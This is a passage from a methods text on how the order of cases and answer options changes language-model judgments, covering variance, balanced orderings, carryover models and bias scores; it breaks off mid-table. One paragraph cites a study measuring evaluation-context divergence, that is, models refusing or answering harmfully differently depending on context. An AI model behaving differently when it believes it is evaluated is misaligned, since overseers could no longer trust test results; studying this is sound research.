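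Whether the variation between orderings counts as error depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. If the aim is only to learn how a model answers in the ten orderings of a particular human study, the only uncertainty comes from chance between runs, and the standard error for ten groups of 20 is $\sqrt{0.8/200}$, or 0.063. If the aim is to estimate the model's judgment over all possible orders, the standard error is 0.155. The usual formula gives 0.070, which is too large for the first purpose and too small for the second. Zhou and colleagues found a larger discrepancy on programming problems. When they pooled all the runs, the confidence intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide for the 99 problems in the test.

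The variance formula also assumes that there are many more possible orderings than the researcher draws. Four cases have only 24 orderings, and if the researcher draws ten different ones, the between-order term is 39% smaller than in the formula. Running all 24 equally often removes that term.

### Balanced sets and random draws

Balanced sets of orderings usually leave less order variance than random draws. In Yuan and Yuan's tests of Qwen3.8-27B, a Williams square left 5.2% of the order variance and six random orderings left 16.6%. At those percentages, about 200 runs in the example with 0.2 and 0.8 would give a standard error of 0.12 with the square and 0.19 with the random orderings.

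Balancing the orderings helps most when many runs share a few orderings. With ten random orderings, each used for 20 runs, the orderings account for five sixths of the variance of the average, so a set that cancelled the order effects completely would reduce the standard error from 0.155 to 0.063. With a separate random ordering for each of the 200 runs, the orderings account for only a fifth of the variance, and cancelling the order effects completely would reduce the standard error from 0.071 to 0.063.

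This may help explain why Li and Ding found only modest gains from Williams squares. They simulated studies that ran each ordering once and aimed to identify the best of six items. When the first position had a strong effect, studies using Williams squares identified the best item 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points more often than those using random shuffles. When position hardly mattered, the squares made no detectable difference.

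The ten orderings in a single square are not independent draws, so the formula usually overstates the error of their average, and one square is not enough to estimate by how much. Using several squares, each with freshly shuffled numbering, solves this because each square counts as one independent unit.

### What repeated runs are worth

How quickly repeated runs stop being useful depends on the intraclass correlation, which differs between models and temperatures. Feng and colleagues measured its components for pairwise comparisons. They had models choose the better of two answers to each of 40 questions, using 48 wordings of the prompt, both orders of the answers and four calls for each combination. They then split the disagreement between verdicts into parts due to wording, order, their interaction, and chance variation between identical calls. The table shows two of these parts for Qwen3.6-27B.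 The last two columns are calculated from them, ignoring wording.

| Temperature | Chance between calls | Order | Order's share | 20 runs of one ordering are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.055 | 13% | 5.6 runs |
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.178 | 97% | 1.0 runs |

At temperature 0, the model gave almost the same verdict every time it saw the same prompt, but its verdicts depended more on the order than before. A researcher who lowered the temperature to get consistent answers would therefore have learned almost nothing from repeating one ordering. In Gemma4-31B-IT, however, the part due to order rose only from 0.058 to 0.063.

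*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares repeating with reordering. It tested twelve imitations of Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to the options it receives instead of writing out an answer. Each model answered 1,700 multiple-choice questions eight times with the options in their original order, and eight times in different orders, including the original. With the order unchanged, the models chose the same option all eight times for 91.9% to 100% of the questions. When the order varied, between 23.2% and 64.2% of the answers that had been correct at first became wrong at least once. Eight identical requests would have made even the least robust model look almost perfectly reliable.

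Models that write their answers can be just as repetitive, like the nearly deterministic Qwen model in Kang's audit. Raising the temperature does not always make a model's answers vary as much as people's. Nunes and colleagues tried ten temperatures for each of their older models and chose the temperature at which the spread of answers was closest to that of human participants. Two of the four still varied significantly less than people, and some models gave the same answer to a question every time.

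Researchers have found similarly high correlations when grouping runs by item. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open models ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question was correct. On the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten ratings of an item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, even at a temperature of 0.7. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the effective number of ratings can't exceed 1/0.5 = 2, however often the model repeats its judgment. Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow their confidence intervals by 14% for the median model and at most 23% for any model. Neither set of correlations carries over to orderings, since items usually differ more than orderings of one item do, but the limit on what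 repeated runs can achieve has the same form.

It is often better to vary something else. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much and reduced it by only about another 5%. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of language learners' requests, using prompts that differ in features such as the order of the rating scale's levels. With one prompt, one model and one run, the reliability of the scores is 0.74 (1 is perfect). Five runs raise it to 0.78, but four calls with two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances for the simulation, so the result shows how to calculate the best design but not what real models do.

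Some tasks need more than a single run. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10.56% and 33.70% of the variance to chance within the same model and prompt, and concludes that comparisons based on one output may reflect only chance. Free-text explanations of moral judgments may vary in the same way, even if the verdicts do not.

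The best number of runs per ordering also depends on what a new ordering costs. Zhou and colleagues derive a formula for the number of runs per problem, which applies equally to orderings. If processing a new ordering costs $c_o$ and each answer costs $c_r$, the number of runs that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget is

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2\, c_o}{\sigma_b^2\, c_r}}.$$

Small groups of runs that share an ordering can be the most efficient design, but large groups seldom are. If a provider charges for the whole prompt on every run, a new ordering costs nothing extra, so each run should have its own. Suppose instead that the software processes a shared prompt only once, and that this costs ten times as much as drawing an answer. With a variance of 0.2 between orderings and 0.8 within them, the formula gives about six runs per ordering. A budget that covers 200 runs with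 separate orderings, for a standard error of 0.071, also covers 137 orderings with six runs each, which lowers the standard error to 0.049. With 200 runs per ordering, the same budget covers only ten orderings, and the standard error rises to 0.143.

Researchers rarely know the two variances in advance, but they can estimate them from a pilot with two or three runs of each ordering. The pilot needs a fair number of orderings. In Kishore's example, which had four prompts, the estimated variance between prompts was 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.996. A pilot with four orderings would leave about as much uncertainty about the variance between orderings.

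For the same reason, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions.

### Conditions with different orderings

Using one ordering for all the responses in a condition can cause a bigger problem when a study compares conditions with different orderings. Suppose a researcher asks a model to judge Push and Switch in the role of a priest and in the role of a doctor. The priest always gets Push first and the doctor always gets Switch first. If the model reacted to order as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants did, it would rate Switch at 4.2 as a priest and 3.2 as a doctor, even if the role made no difference. The researcher could not tell whether role or order caused the difference, because the two always change together, a problem statisticians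 call confounding.

Choosing each condition's ordering at random does not solve the problem. Suppose two conditions have no real difference between them, each has 200 runs, and the variances are the same as before. If all the runs in a condition share one random ordering, a standard test at the 5% level will find a significant difference about 78% of the time. If each condition has its own ten random orderings, this falls to about 38%. With a new random ordering for every run, it is 5%.

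A small programming error can also introduce confounding, as it did in two of the experiments by Nunes and colleagues. These tested whether instructions about time pressure change how models apply rules. For example, a rule bans shoes in a flat to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the text of the rule but not its purpose, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet does the reverse. In the human experiment, people who had to answer within four seconds relied more on purpose than those who had to wait 15 seconds. The models took no extra time in either condition, and only the instructions differed.

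The human experiment had 12 groups in the fast condition, where each person judged eight scenarios, and 24 groups in the slow condition, where each person judged four. This kept the total time similar for the participants. Nunes and colleagues swapped the two sets of groups by mistake:

| | Fast condition | Slow condition |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 groups, 8 scenarios each | 24 groups, 4 scenarios each |
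| Models | 24 groups, 4 scenarios each | 12 groups, 8 scenarios each |

The researchers disclose the error and do not believe it materially changed the results. They may be right, but each condition used only one set of groups, so comparing the conditions can't confirm it. Claude 3 Opus classified text-only violations as breaking the rule 98% of the time in the slow condition and 89% in the fast one, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did so 70% and 54% of the time. The instructions, the number of scenarios, or the particular groups may explain these differences. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90b showed no significant effect of the condition. These models are outdated, but the swap also affected a second experiment with four newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which responded to the condition.

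The human study was also confounded, because the number of scenarios changed with the condition. The swap reversed the direction of this confounding in the model study. If judging more scenarios made people and models rely more on the text, this would have weakened the difference between the conditions in people and strengthened it in models. A correct copy would have had the same confounding as the human study, making the two easier to compare.

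To study the models alone, the researchers could have used all 36 groups in both conditions. The original study gave the slow group fewer scenarios to save people's time, which is not a constraint for models. If the data include the position of each scenario, a partial check is also possible by comparing the four-scenario runs with the first four answers of the eight-scenario runs. All of these answers come after at most three earlier scenarios, although the groups still differ.

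### Shared and separate orderings

Giving every condition or model the same orderings prevents this kind of confounding. It also makes comparisons more precise if the models react to order in similar ways. Let *r* be the correlation between the order effects of two models. If both models receive the same *G* orderings, with *m* runs each, the variance of the difference between their averages is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}_1 - \bar{y}_2) = \frac{2\sigma_b^2(1-r)}{G} + \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{Gm}.$$

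If each model gets its own random orderings, the order effects are unrelated and the factor $(1-r)$ disappears. The table shows the standard error of the difference for a correlation of 0.5 and the same variances as before.

| Orderings per model | Runs per ordering | Separate orderings | Shared orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

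Using the same ten orderings for every model reduces the standard error from 0.22 to 0.17. With separate orderings, the researcher would need about 18 per model to get the same precision. But the result still depends on those ten orderings. More runs cannot reduce the standard error below 0.14, and if one model happens to do well in those ten, the researcher will not notice.

Sharing orderings is harmful if the two models react to order in opposite ways. With a correlation of −0.5, the standard error is 0.26 for ten shared orderings and 0.22 for separate ones. This could happen in practice, since Armstrong found that a yes to one question made a yes to the next less likely in most models but more likely in others. The correlation could also be low or negative between a model and a human sample.

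A study that compares models should normally give them the same orderings, because sharing makes the estimated difference between models more precise. A study that uses several models to estimate a common answer should not, because sharing makes their joint average less precise. Two models with ten shared orderings cover only ten orderings in total, instead of 20. In the example, the standard error of the joint average is 0.13 with shared orderings and 0.11 with separate ones.

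*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) used shared orderings to compare how sixteen models interpret psychotherapy cases. In each run, a model read one of 15 short case descriptions and interpreted it using one or more of ten therapeutic approaches listed in the prompt. The study varied only option order, meaning the order of this list. A Williams square gave ten orderings, which were the same for every model and case. Each model had three runs per ordering, or 30 per case and 450 in total, which made 7,200 planned responses across all models.

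Using each ordering for three runs reduces precision only slightly. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.4, so 30 runs give about as much precision as 21 runs with separate random orderings, not counting any benefit from the balance of the square.

The main measurement required the models in a run to receive the list in the same order. Vega-Barbas and colleagues calculated how much the sixteen responses in a run differed, expressed as an effective number of distinct interpretations. This number would be 1 if all the responses were the same and 16 if they had nothing in common. The average was 1.69. If the models had received different orders, some of this diversity could have come from the order.

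This difficulty affected a later comparison. To measure the diversity of a single model, the researchers drew sixteen of its responses to the same case and found an average diversity of 1.43. These responses came from different orderings, which may have made them more varied than sixteen responses from one ordering. The gap of 0.26 between the panel and the single model therefore probably understates the difference. A fair comparison would have required sixteen responses from the same model in the same ordering, but there were only three. Researchers who may later want to analyse individual orderings need larger groups, even if this makes the overall average less precise.

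Vega-Barbas and colleagues also did not estimate how much of the variation between runs came from the order of the list. About a third of the variance in how far a model's response differed from the others remained unexplained, and they name order and chance as possible causes. They ran each combination of model, case and ordering three times, so their data should be enough to estimate how much order contributed.

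If all 15 cases use the same orderings, order effects that are similar from case to case do not average out. Sharing orderings between models does not cause this problem. With a correlation of 0.5 between the order effects of any two cases, the order variance of an average over 15 cases is 1 + 14 × 0.5 = 8 times as large with shared random orderings as with separate ones. A Williams square reduces this variance but does not eliminate it. It would be better to shuffle the numbering of the square anew for each case and give all the models the same orderings within a case. The comparison between models would keep the advantage of shared orderings, and the study would cover up to 150 orderings without needing more responses.

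A researcher who also varies the wording of the prompt has to decide how to combine wordings with orderings. Feng and colleagues compared two ways of using four calls to judge a pair of answers. The first uses two wordings, each with the answers in both orders. The second uses four wordings, two with the answers in one order and two with them reversed. Both cancel the average effect of order. The verdicts and the effect of order can both vary from wording to wording. Feng and colleagues proved that using four wordings gives the smaller error if the verdicts vary more, and that using two wordings in both orders is better if the effect of order varies more.

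### What to record for each run

Researchers can check for most of these problems afterwards if they save the following for every run:

- the complete ordering, as a list of cases or options, since a label like "ordering 3" is useless if the key gets lost
- the position of every answer in the run and, for options, both the letter and the content the model chose
- the seed for the ordering, and the seed for the model's random draws if the software allows one
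- the condition, the response group and, if the orderings come from several squares, the square
- failed attempts, retries and exclusions, with the reason for each
- the exact model version, the date, the settings and the unprocessed response

Kishore recommends recording version identifiers and access dates because companies update their models without notice. Vega-Barbas and colleagues also saved a digital fingerprint of the prompt template and of the file with the case descriptions. If anyone changes a single character in either, the fingerprint no longer matches.

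Exclusions need the most attention because they can unbalance a design. Vega-Barbas and colleagues lost 40 responses to failed requests, 38 of them from one model. The losses fell in one stretch of the run sequence, probably because of a temporary fault at the provider. If a researcher sends all the runs of one ordering before starting the next, a fault like this can remove most of a response group. Sending the runs in random order spreads the losses over all the groups.

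A further 78 responses were unusable, for example because they repeated one character or were in the wrong language. The software accepted them because it only checked that a response was not empty. They made up about 1% of the responses, but removing them reduced the unexplained variance by 92%. The researchers set the exclusion rules only after they noticed the problem, but did not base them on which model wrote a response or how much it differed from the others.

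Replacing failed runs does not necessarily restore the balance. Nunes and colleagues ran GPT-4o 240 times, but only 154 runs passed an attention check, so they added another 120 and ended up with 228 valid runs. They also drew the groups of scenarios for the new runs at random, so any group that caused more failures than others would still be underrepresented. It is safer to repeat a failed run with the same ordering, up to a limit fixed in advance.

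## Estimating results from runs in different orders

A researcher can use the same set of runs to estimate several quantities, and has to choose one before computing an average. Statisticians call the chosen quantity the estimand. For one case in a series, the estimand could be the model's answer when the case comes first, the average over all orderings, or the answer under one stated ordering.

The Clinton and Gore poll gives a different gap for each:

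| Estimand | Clinton | Gore | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer when asked first | 50% | 68% | 18 points |
| Answer when asked second | 57% | 60% | 3 points |
| Clinton first, then Gore | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Gore first, then Clinton | 57% | 68% | 11 points |
| Average over both orders | 53.5% | 64% | 10.5 points |

Pooling all the answers gives a gap of 10.5 points between the two men, which matches neither the gap in the first position (18) nor that in the second (3). It is close to the gap within each order, so it fairly summarizes how people rated the two men one after the other. Two psychologists quoted by Widdows and colleagues call the first-position answers "non-comparative" and the others "comparative". Half of the pooled answers here are non-comparative, but in a poll about ten politicians only a tenth would be, so the pooled average also depends on the length of the list.

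The first-position answer suits a claim about how a model judges a case on its own, but it uses only a fraction of the data. If 1,200 runs each present six cases in successive turns, each case comes first in about 200 of them, which makes the standard error about 2.4 times as large as with 1,200 independent answers. Presenting each case in its own run estimates the same quantity with less computation. The average over all orderings suits a claim about how a model judges a case alongside the other cases in the set. The answer under a stated ordering suits a replication of a human study or a test of software that always presents its material in the same sequence.

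### From raw answers to an estimate

The analysis starts by translating every answer back to the case or option it refers to, because "B" can mean something different in each ordering. Ok and colleagues give an example from Phi-3-mini, an older small model. Asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, it answered A in all four rotations of the options, but A referred to a different option each time: heat, electrical, solar and light. Yes/no answers also need translating if the researcher swaps the labels. Kang asked each pair of questions under every assignment of labels to answers and translated the labels back before pooling. The assignment alone changed several of the results.

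A table of the average answer at each position shows the size and shape of any position effect if the same cases appear at every position. The table in *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) doesn't meet this condition. When a model received a draft solution and four candidate answers, it solved 73% of the problems whose correct answer came first, 55% of those with it second, 49% with it third and 63% with it fourth. These were different problems at each position, so the ones with the correct answer first may have been easier. When the researchers reordered the candidates on 97 problems, a different position had the highest score, but the problems at each position had also changed. Testing each problem with its correct answer in all four positions would avoid this.

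With conditions to compare, the researcher can fit a model such as

$$y = \mu + \alpha_k + p_j + d_{kj} + b_g + e.$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the effect of condition *k*, $p_j$ the effect of position *j*, $d_{kj}$ their interaction, $b_g$ the shift due to ordering *g*, and *e* the chance variation of the run. In a balanced design, a position effect that is the same in every condition cancels out of the comparison, but an interaction does not. Suppose a model playing a priest rates Switch 3.2 when it comes first and 4.2 after Push, but playing a doctor rates it 3.6 in both orders. The priest's rating is 0.4 below the doctor's when Switch comes first and 0.6 above it after Push. The average difference is 0.1, and a researcher who reports only that average will conclude that the role hardly matters.

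The interaction between order and another variable can be larger than the overall effect of order. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) varied whether a man or a woman came first in questions about three professions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, order accounted for 12% of the variance that the other terms left unexplained, and the interaction between order and profession accounted for 29%. Subtracting the same order effect from all three professions would therefore have given wrong results for each.

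*AMEL* (2026) measured how earlier messages in a conversation shift the judgments of 12 models, and found that the shift depends on the kind of item. On ambiguous items, a history full of yes answers moved the score by 0.200 compared with a neutral history. On clearly negative items, the interaction was −0.196, which reduces the shift to 0.004. The study also gave each model and each item a random effect, an offset that the analysis treats as a draw from a larger population. Differences between models made up 2.6% of the variance and differences between items 6.6%.

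If the researcher drew the orderings at random and wants to generalise to others, the analysis needs a random effect for ordering. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* describes what psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy, in which researchers treat a sample of stimuli as if it were all the stimuli they wanted to know about, and the variance they leave out inflates other effects. The same can happen with a sample of orderings. The analysis also needs a random effect for run, because each run yields answers to several cases. If the effect of the condition may differ between orderings, that difference needs a random effect too.

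Averaging within each group of related responses is a simpler analysis and often good enough. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends it when the study is about the group averages. With ten random orderings of 20 runs each, the researcher treats the ten averages as ten data points. In the earlier example, with a variance of 0.2 between orderings and 0.8 within them, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.49. This gives a standard error of 0.155, which already accounts for the design effect. With only ten data points, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96.

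The researcher can also resample whole orderings by drawing ten from the original ten with replacement, keeping all the runs of each, and recomputing the result. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) did this with 20 test items, keeping all 84 responses to each, and gave every copy of an item a new label so that the analysis would not merge duplicates. For refusals, the p-value was 0.062, close to the 0.050 from the standard formula. For harmful responses, which were rare, it was 0.18 instead of 0.025. Some resamples contained so few harmful responses that their standard errors became unstable. The study kept 0.025 as its main result, partly because the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples, but a result that depends this much on the method needs more items.

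If the study ran all 24 orderings of four cases, there are no others to generalise to, so the researcher should keep all 24 and resample runs within each ordering. With Williams squares, the researcher should resample complete squares, because drawing single rows destroys the balance.

Missing answers can bias any of these results. Suppose that a model says yes in 80 of 100 runs of one ordering. In the other ordering, half of the 100 runs are excluded for failing an attention check, and 20 of the remaining 50 say yes. The raw average is 100 out of 150, or 67%, while the average of the two orderings is 60%. Weighting the orderings equally is right if the failures had nothing to do with the answers. Otherwise, the true figure could be anywhere from 50% (if all 50 missing answers were no) to 75% (if all were yes). A count of exclusions for each ordering and condition shows whether this is a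 concern.

### A model of carryover between ratings

The ordering effect $b_g$ covers everything that differs between sequences, but it does not describe how one answer affects the next. Li and Ding developed and tested such a description. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept or reject 30 research proposals, one after another in a shared context. They repeated this in 200 batches, which gave 6,000 ratings per model. Each batch used a new random order, which was the same for all three models.

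Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. Li and Ding resampled whole batches to get a 95% interval for this 6.4-point gap, which ran from 3.9 to 8.9 points.

Two other things affect this comparison. Each proposal appears only once per batch, so after a good proposal the remaining ones are slightly worse on average. With 30 proposals, this can produce a gap of up to about 3.4 points (1/29) even if no rating influences another. If Gemini's ratings are stricter in some batches than in others, neighbouring ratings become more alike, which hides part of the carryover. Separating these influences requires a statistical model.

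Li and Ding use a Markov generalised linear mixed model. For proposal *v* at position *j* of batch *t*,

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_v + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k Y_{j-k} + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}_{j=1} + u_t\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

- $\theta_v$ is the quality of the proposal as the model judges it, in log-odds (also called logits).
- $Y_{j-k}$ is 1 if the model accepted the proposal *k* places earlier and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_k$ is the effect of that acceptance.
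- $\gamma$ applies only to the first proposal in the batch.
- $u_t$ is the leniency of the batch, a random effect.

"Markov" means that only the last *K* ratings matter. Standard software for mixed models can fit the equation, because the earlier ratings enter like any other predictor. If the model accepts a proposal every time, the proposal's quality has no finite estimate, because a higher value always fits slightly better. The usual remedy is a weak prior, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

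| Model | Accepted overall | Earlier ratings with a clear effect | Variance between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | The last | 0.446 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.5% | The last and the third-last | 1.173 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% | The last three | 0.418 |

In all three models, accepting one proposal made accepting the next less likely, as a yes did in most of the models that Armstrong studied. The effect of the last rating was −0.529 for Gemini and −1.055 for Claude. A proposal with a 50% chance of being accepted after a rejection would have a 37% chance after an acceptance with Gemini and a 26% chance with Claude.

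Claude also accepted the first proposal in a batch far more readily. For six proposals of equal quality, Li and Ding calculated these acceptance rates from the fitted effects of the last rating and the first position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 70% | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 42% | 54% | 51% | 52% | 51% |

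Claude almost always accepts the first proposal, which makes it less likely to accept the second. It often rejects the second, which makes it more likely to accept the third. For Gemini, the first proposal's lower starting level happens to cancel the advantage of not following an acceptance. A researcher who looked only at Gemini's averages by position would see almost no difference between positions, even though each rating affects the next.

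To check the model, Li and Ding collected 100 batches in new orders and, without refitting the model, used it to simulate 500 datasets in the same orders. They then compared how often each combination of accept and reject occurred in pairs of ratings one, two or three places apart. Of the 36 frequencies across the three judges, 34 fell within the simulations' 95% ranges, which were narrow (1.3 to 5.5 points wide). The other two were for GPT-5.4-mini, which accepted proposals two and three places after a rejection slightly more often than the model predicted.

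That is good evidence that the equation describes runs of accepts and rejects for these 30 proposals, but weaker evidence that it describes other material, because the check involved no new proposals. The equation also assumes that an earlier case matters only through its rating, so it makes no difference which proposal the model has just accepted. This is doubtful for Push and Switch, since a verdict on Push may affect Switch far more than it affects an unrelated dilemma. A researcher could add a term for a specific pair, but estimating one for every ordered pair of 30 cases would require 870 terms.

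### Ranking items and comparing groups

Simple acceptance rates are usually enough to find the best proposal. A better proposal has a higher chance of acceptance in any context, and random orders give all proposals nearly the same mix of contexts. The mixes differ slightly because no proposal follows itself. Li and Ding prove that, with enough batches, the best item ranks first if its acceptance rate exceeds the runner-up's by more than a certain margin. With Gemini's carryover, that margin is 2.3 points for 30 items and 11.7 for six. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the best item may also rank first with a smaller lead.

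Fitting the model can still help when data are scarce. In simulations with six nearly equal items, a judge with Claude's uneven profile, and 6 to 18 randomly ordered batches, choosing the item with the highest fitted quality found the best item about three percentage points more often than choosing the one with the highest acceptance rate. The two methods did equally well with Gemini's flat profile. Using Williams squares instead of random orders slightly improved the results from acceptance rates but did not detectably improve those from the fitted model, which already allows for position.

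Comparing groups of items is harder because the relation between quality and acceptance is curved. For example, one group might have two proposals of quality 1, while another has one of quality 0 and one of quality 2.

| Qualities | Mean quality | Acceptance rates | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.731 and 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.500 and 0.881 | 0.690 |

The groups have equal mean quality, but the judge accepts 4.1 percentage points more of the first. Raising quality from 1 to 2 increases the acceptance rate by 0.150, while lowering it from 1 to 0 reduces the rate by 0.231, because the curve flattens as the rate approaches 1. Carryover doesn't cause this difference, and no choice of orderings removes it.

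For groups *A* and *B* with the same mean quality $\mu$ and similar shapes, the difference in mean acceptance is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi''(\mu)\,(s_A^2 - s_B^2),$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of quality within a group and $\pi''$ is the curvature of the acceptance rate, averaged over contexts. In the example, the formula gives 4.5 points, close to the actual 4.1. Carryover and batch leniency enter through $\pi$, since they determine on which part of the curve the items lie.

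More data makes the discrepancy more likely to appear statistically significant. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with equal mean quality but very different spreads. A test of the acceptance rates at the 5% level found a significant difference in 18.1% of simulations with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. The standard test from the fitted model found one in 3.8% to 5.5% of simulations. A version that resampled batches was unreliable with only 30 batches, finding a difference in 18.2% of simulations, but this fell to between 6.0% and 8.2% with more batches. Using Williams squares made no difference to the problem. When the groups differed in mean quality and had equal spreads, all the methods detected the difference about equally often.

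The fitted model does not need to represent the judge's memory exactly. When a simulated judge reacted to its last three ratings and the analysis allowed for only one, the rate of false findings fell from 24.5% with 30 batches to 5.5% with 150. For the acceptance rates, however, it rose from 26.0% to 70.5%.

Li and Ding also compared the methods on real data. Two statistical techniques had each picked out pairs of related terms from statistics papers, and human evaluators in 2020 had judged the newer technique's pairs more meaningful. The three models rated the 15 pairs unique to each technique in 160 shuffled batches. Positive differences favour the newer technique.

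| Judge | Difference in acceptance | p | Difference in mean quality | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +9.2 points | < 10⁻¹² | +2.30 | < 10⁻¹² |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.7 points | 0.31 | +1.16 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.8 points | 3 × 10⁻¹² | −0.18 | 0.24 |

Li and Ding call Gemini's acceptance rates confidently wrong and the fitted result rightly inconclusive. The example is less decisive than they suggest, partly because the human evaluation comes from the paper in which Li and others introduced the newer technique. That evaluation also cannot show Gemini's own judgments, which the method aims to recover. Gemini rated 60% of the pairs the same way every time, and for those pairs the data only show that quality is very high or very low. How high or low it is, and the group's mean, depend largely on the prior.

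### Bias or another estimand

Whether the acceptance rates are biased depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the example with two groups, a judge with those qualities accepts 73.1% of one group and 69.0% of the other. If the question is how many proposals from each group will pass, averaging over random orders estimates these rates correctly. Li and Ding define a group's quality as its mean on the logit scale, and the gap of 4.1 points is a bias only when it is used to estimate the difference between the groups' means on that scale.

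The best reason to prefer the logit scale is that acceptance rates depend on how strict the judge is. Suppose a stricter prompt, or a run of earlier acceptances, lowers every quality in the example by 2. The groups now have qualities of −1 and −1, and of −2 and 0. The judge accepts 26.9% of the first group and 31.0% of the second, which reverses the comparison even though every quality fell by the same amount. The difference in mean quality is zero before and after the change. A claim that a model values one kind of case more than another should not depend on strictness in this way.

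A weakness of the logit scale is that it magnifies small differences between acceptance rates near 0% or 100%. An acceptance rate of 99% corresponds to a quality of 4.6, and 99.9% to 6.9. These rates are hard to distinguish even with hundreds of runs, but the difference of 2.3 in quality can outweigh everything else in a small group. The problem is serious for models that give the same answer almost every time, as many do.

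A study that reports how often a model approves of certain acts can report the average of the approval rates and state which orderings it covers. A study that claims a general preference between two groups of cases should also fit the logit model, try more than one prior, and report the rate for each case. If the two analyses disagree, the spread within the groups is probably the reason. Li and Ding worked only with accept/reject ratings. Scales with more points need a different model, and researchers would have to recalculate the size of the discrepancy.

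### Flip rate and positional skew

Researchers often summarise a model's option-order bias in one number. They calculate how often the model chooses each letter over all questions and orderings, then take the standard deviation of these shares. If the model chooses each of four letters 25% of the time, this pooled bias score is 0. Ok and colleagues proved that the score equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. The flip rate is the share of questions for which the content of the model's answer changes when the options are reordered. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those questions alone.

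The proof requires a set of orderings in which every option takes every position equally often, such as a rotation. If the model always chooses the same content, its choice moves through all *K* positions along with that content. The answers to such a question fall equally on every letter, with a share of 1/*K* each. Only questions with changing answers can make the totals uneven. Let *F* be the flip rate, and let $g(r)$ be the share of the answers to the changing questions that fall on letter *r*. The share over all questions is then

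$$f(r) = (1-F)\,\frac{1}{K} + F\,g(r).$$

Subtracting 1/*K* from both sides gives

$$f(r) - \frac{1}{K} = F\left(g(r) - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

Every deviation from an even split among the changing questions thus shrinks by the factor *F*, and so does the standard deviation:

$$\operatorname{SD}(f) = F \times \operatorname{SD}(g).$$

Two invented models show why the product alone tells a researcher little:

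| | Flip rate | Changing answers on A, B, C, D | Skew | All answers on A, B, C, D | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20% | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.087 | 28%, 24%, 24%, 24% | 0.017 |
| Model Y | 10% | 55%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 0.173 | 28%, 24%, 24%, 24% | 0.017 |

Order affects twice as many questions in Model X, but the pooled scores are identical. Pooled scores can also mislead in real comparisons. Ok and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further. In 16% of the pairs where both the pooled score and the flip rate clearly changed, the two moved in opposite directions.

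If the orderings are unbalanced, questions with constant answers also add to the unevenness. In tests with four random orderings per question, the pooled score typically differed from the product by about a sixth. The researcher can correct for this without knowing the right answers by subtracting the unevenness that the constant answers produce under the orderings used.

The flip rate depends on how many orderings the researcher runs. Ok and colleagues tried all 24 orderings of four options on some combinations of model and benchmark. For those combinations, the flip rate averaged 37.7% over the four rotations and 47.2% over all 24 orderings. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of orderings are therefore not comparable.

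### Remedies and what they change

Ok and colleagues tested several remedies for option bias on the same 41 open models and 12 benchmarks that they used to study letter preferences. The models have up to 72 billion parameters and come from older families such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. One type of remedy, which includes PriDe and batch calibration, divides each letter's probability by the model's estimated preference for that letter. Another, the reversal product, presents each question with its options in one order and in the reverse order, multiplies each option's two probabilities and chooses the option with the largest product.

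The table covers the benchmarks with at least three options. It gives the flip rate and skew as typical changes relative to no remedy. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst letters for the correct answer. The last two columns are also in percentage points.

| Remedy | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy gap | Change in accuracy | Change in constant wrong answers |
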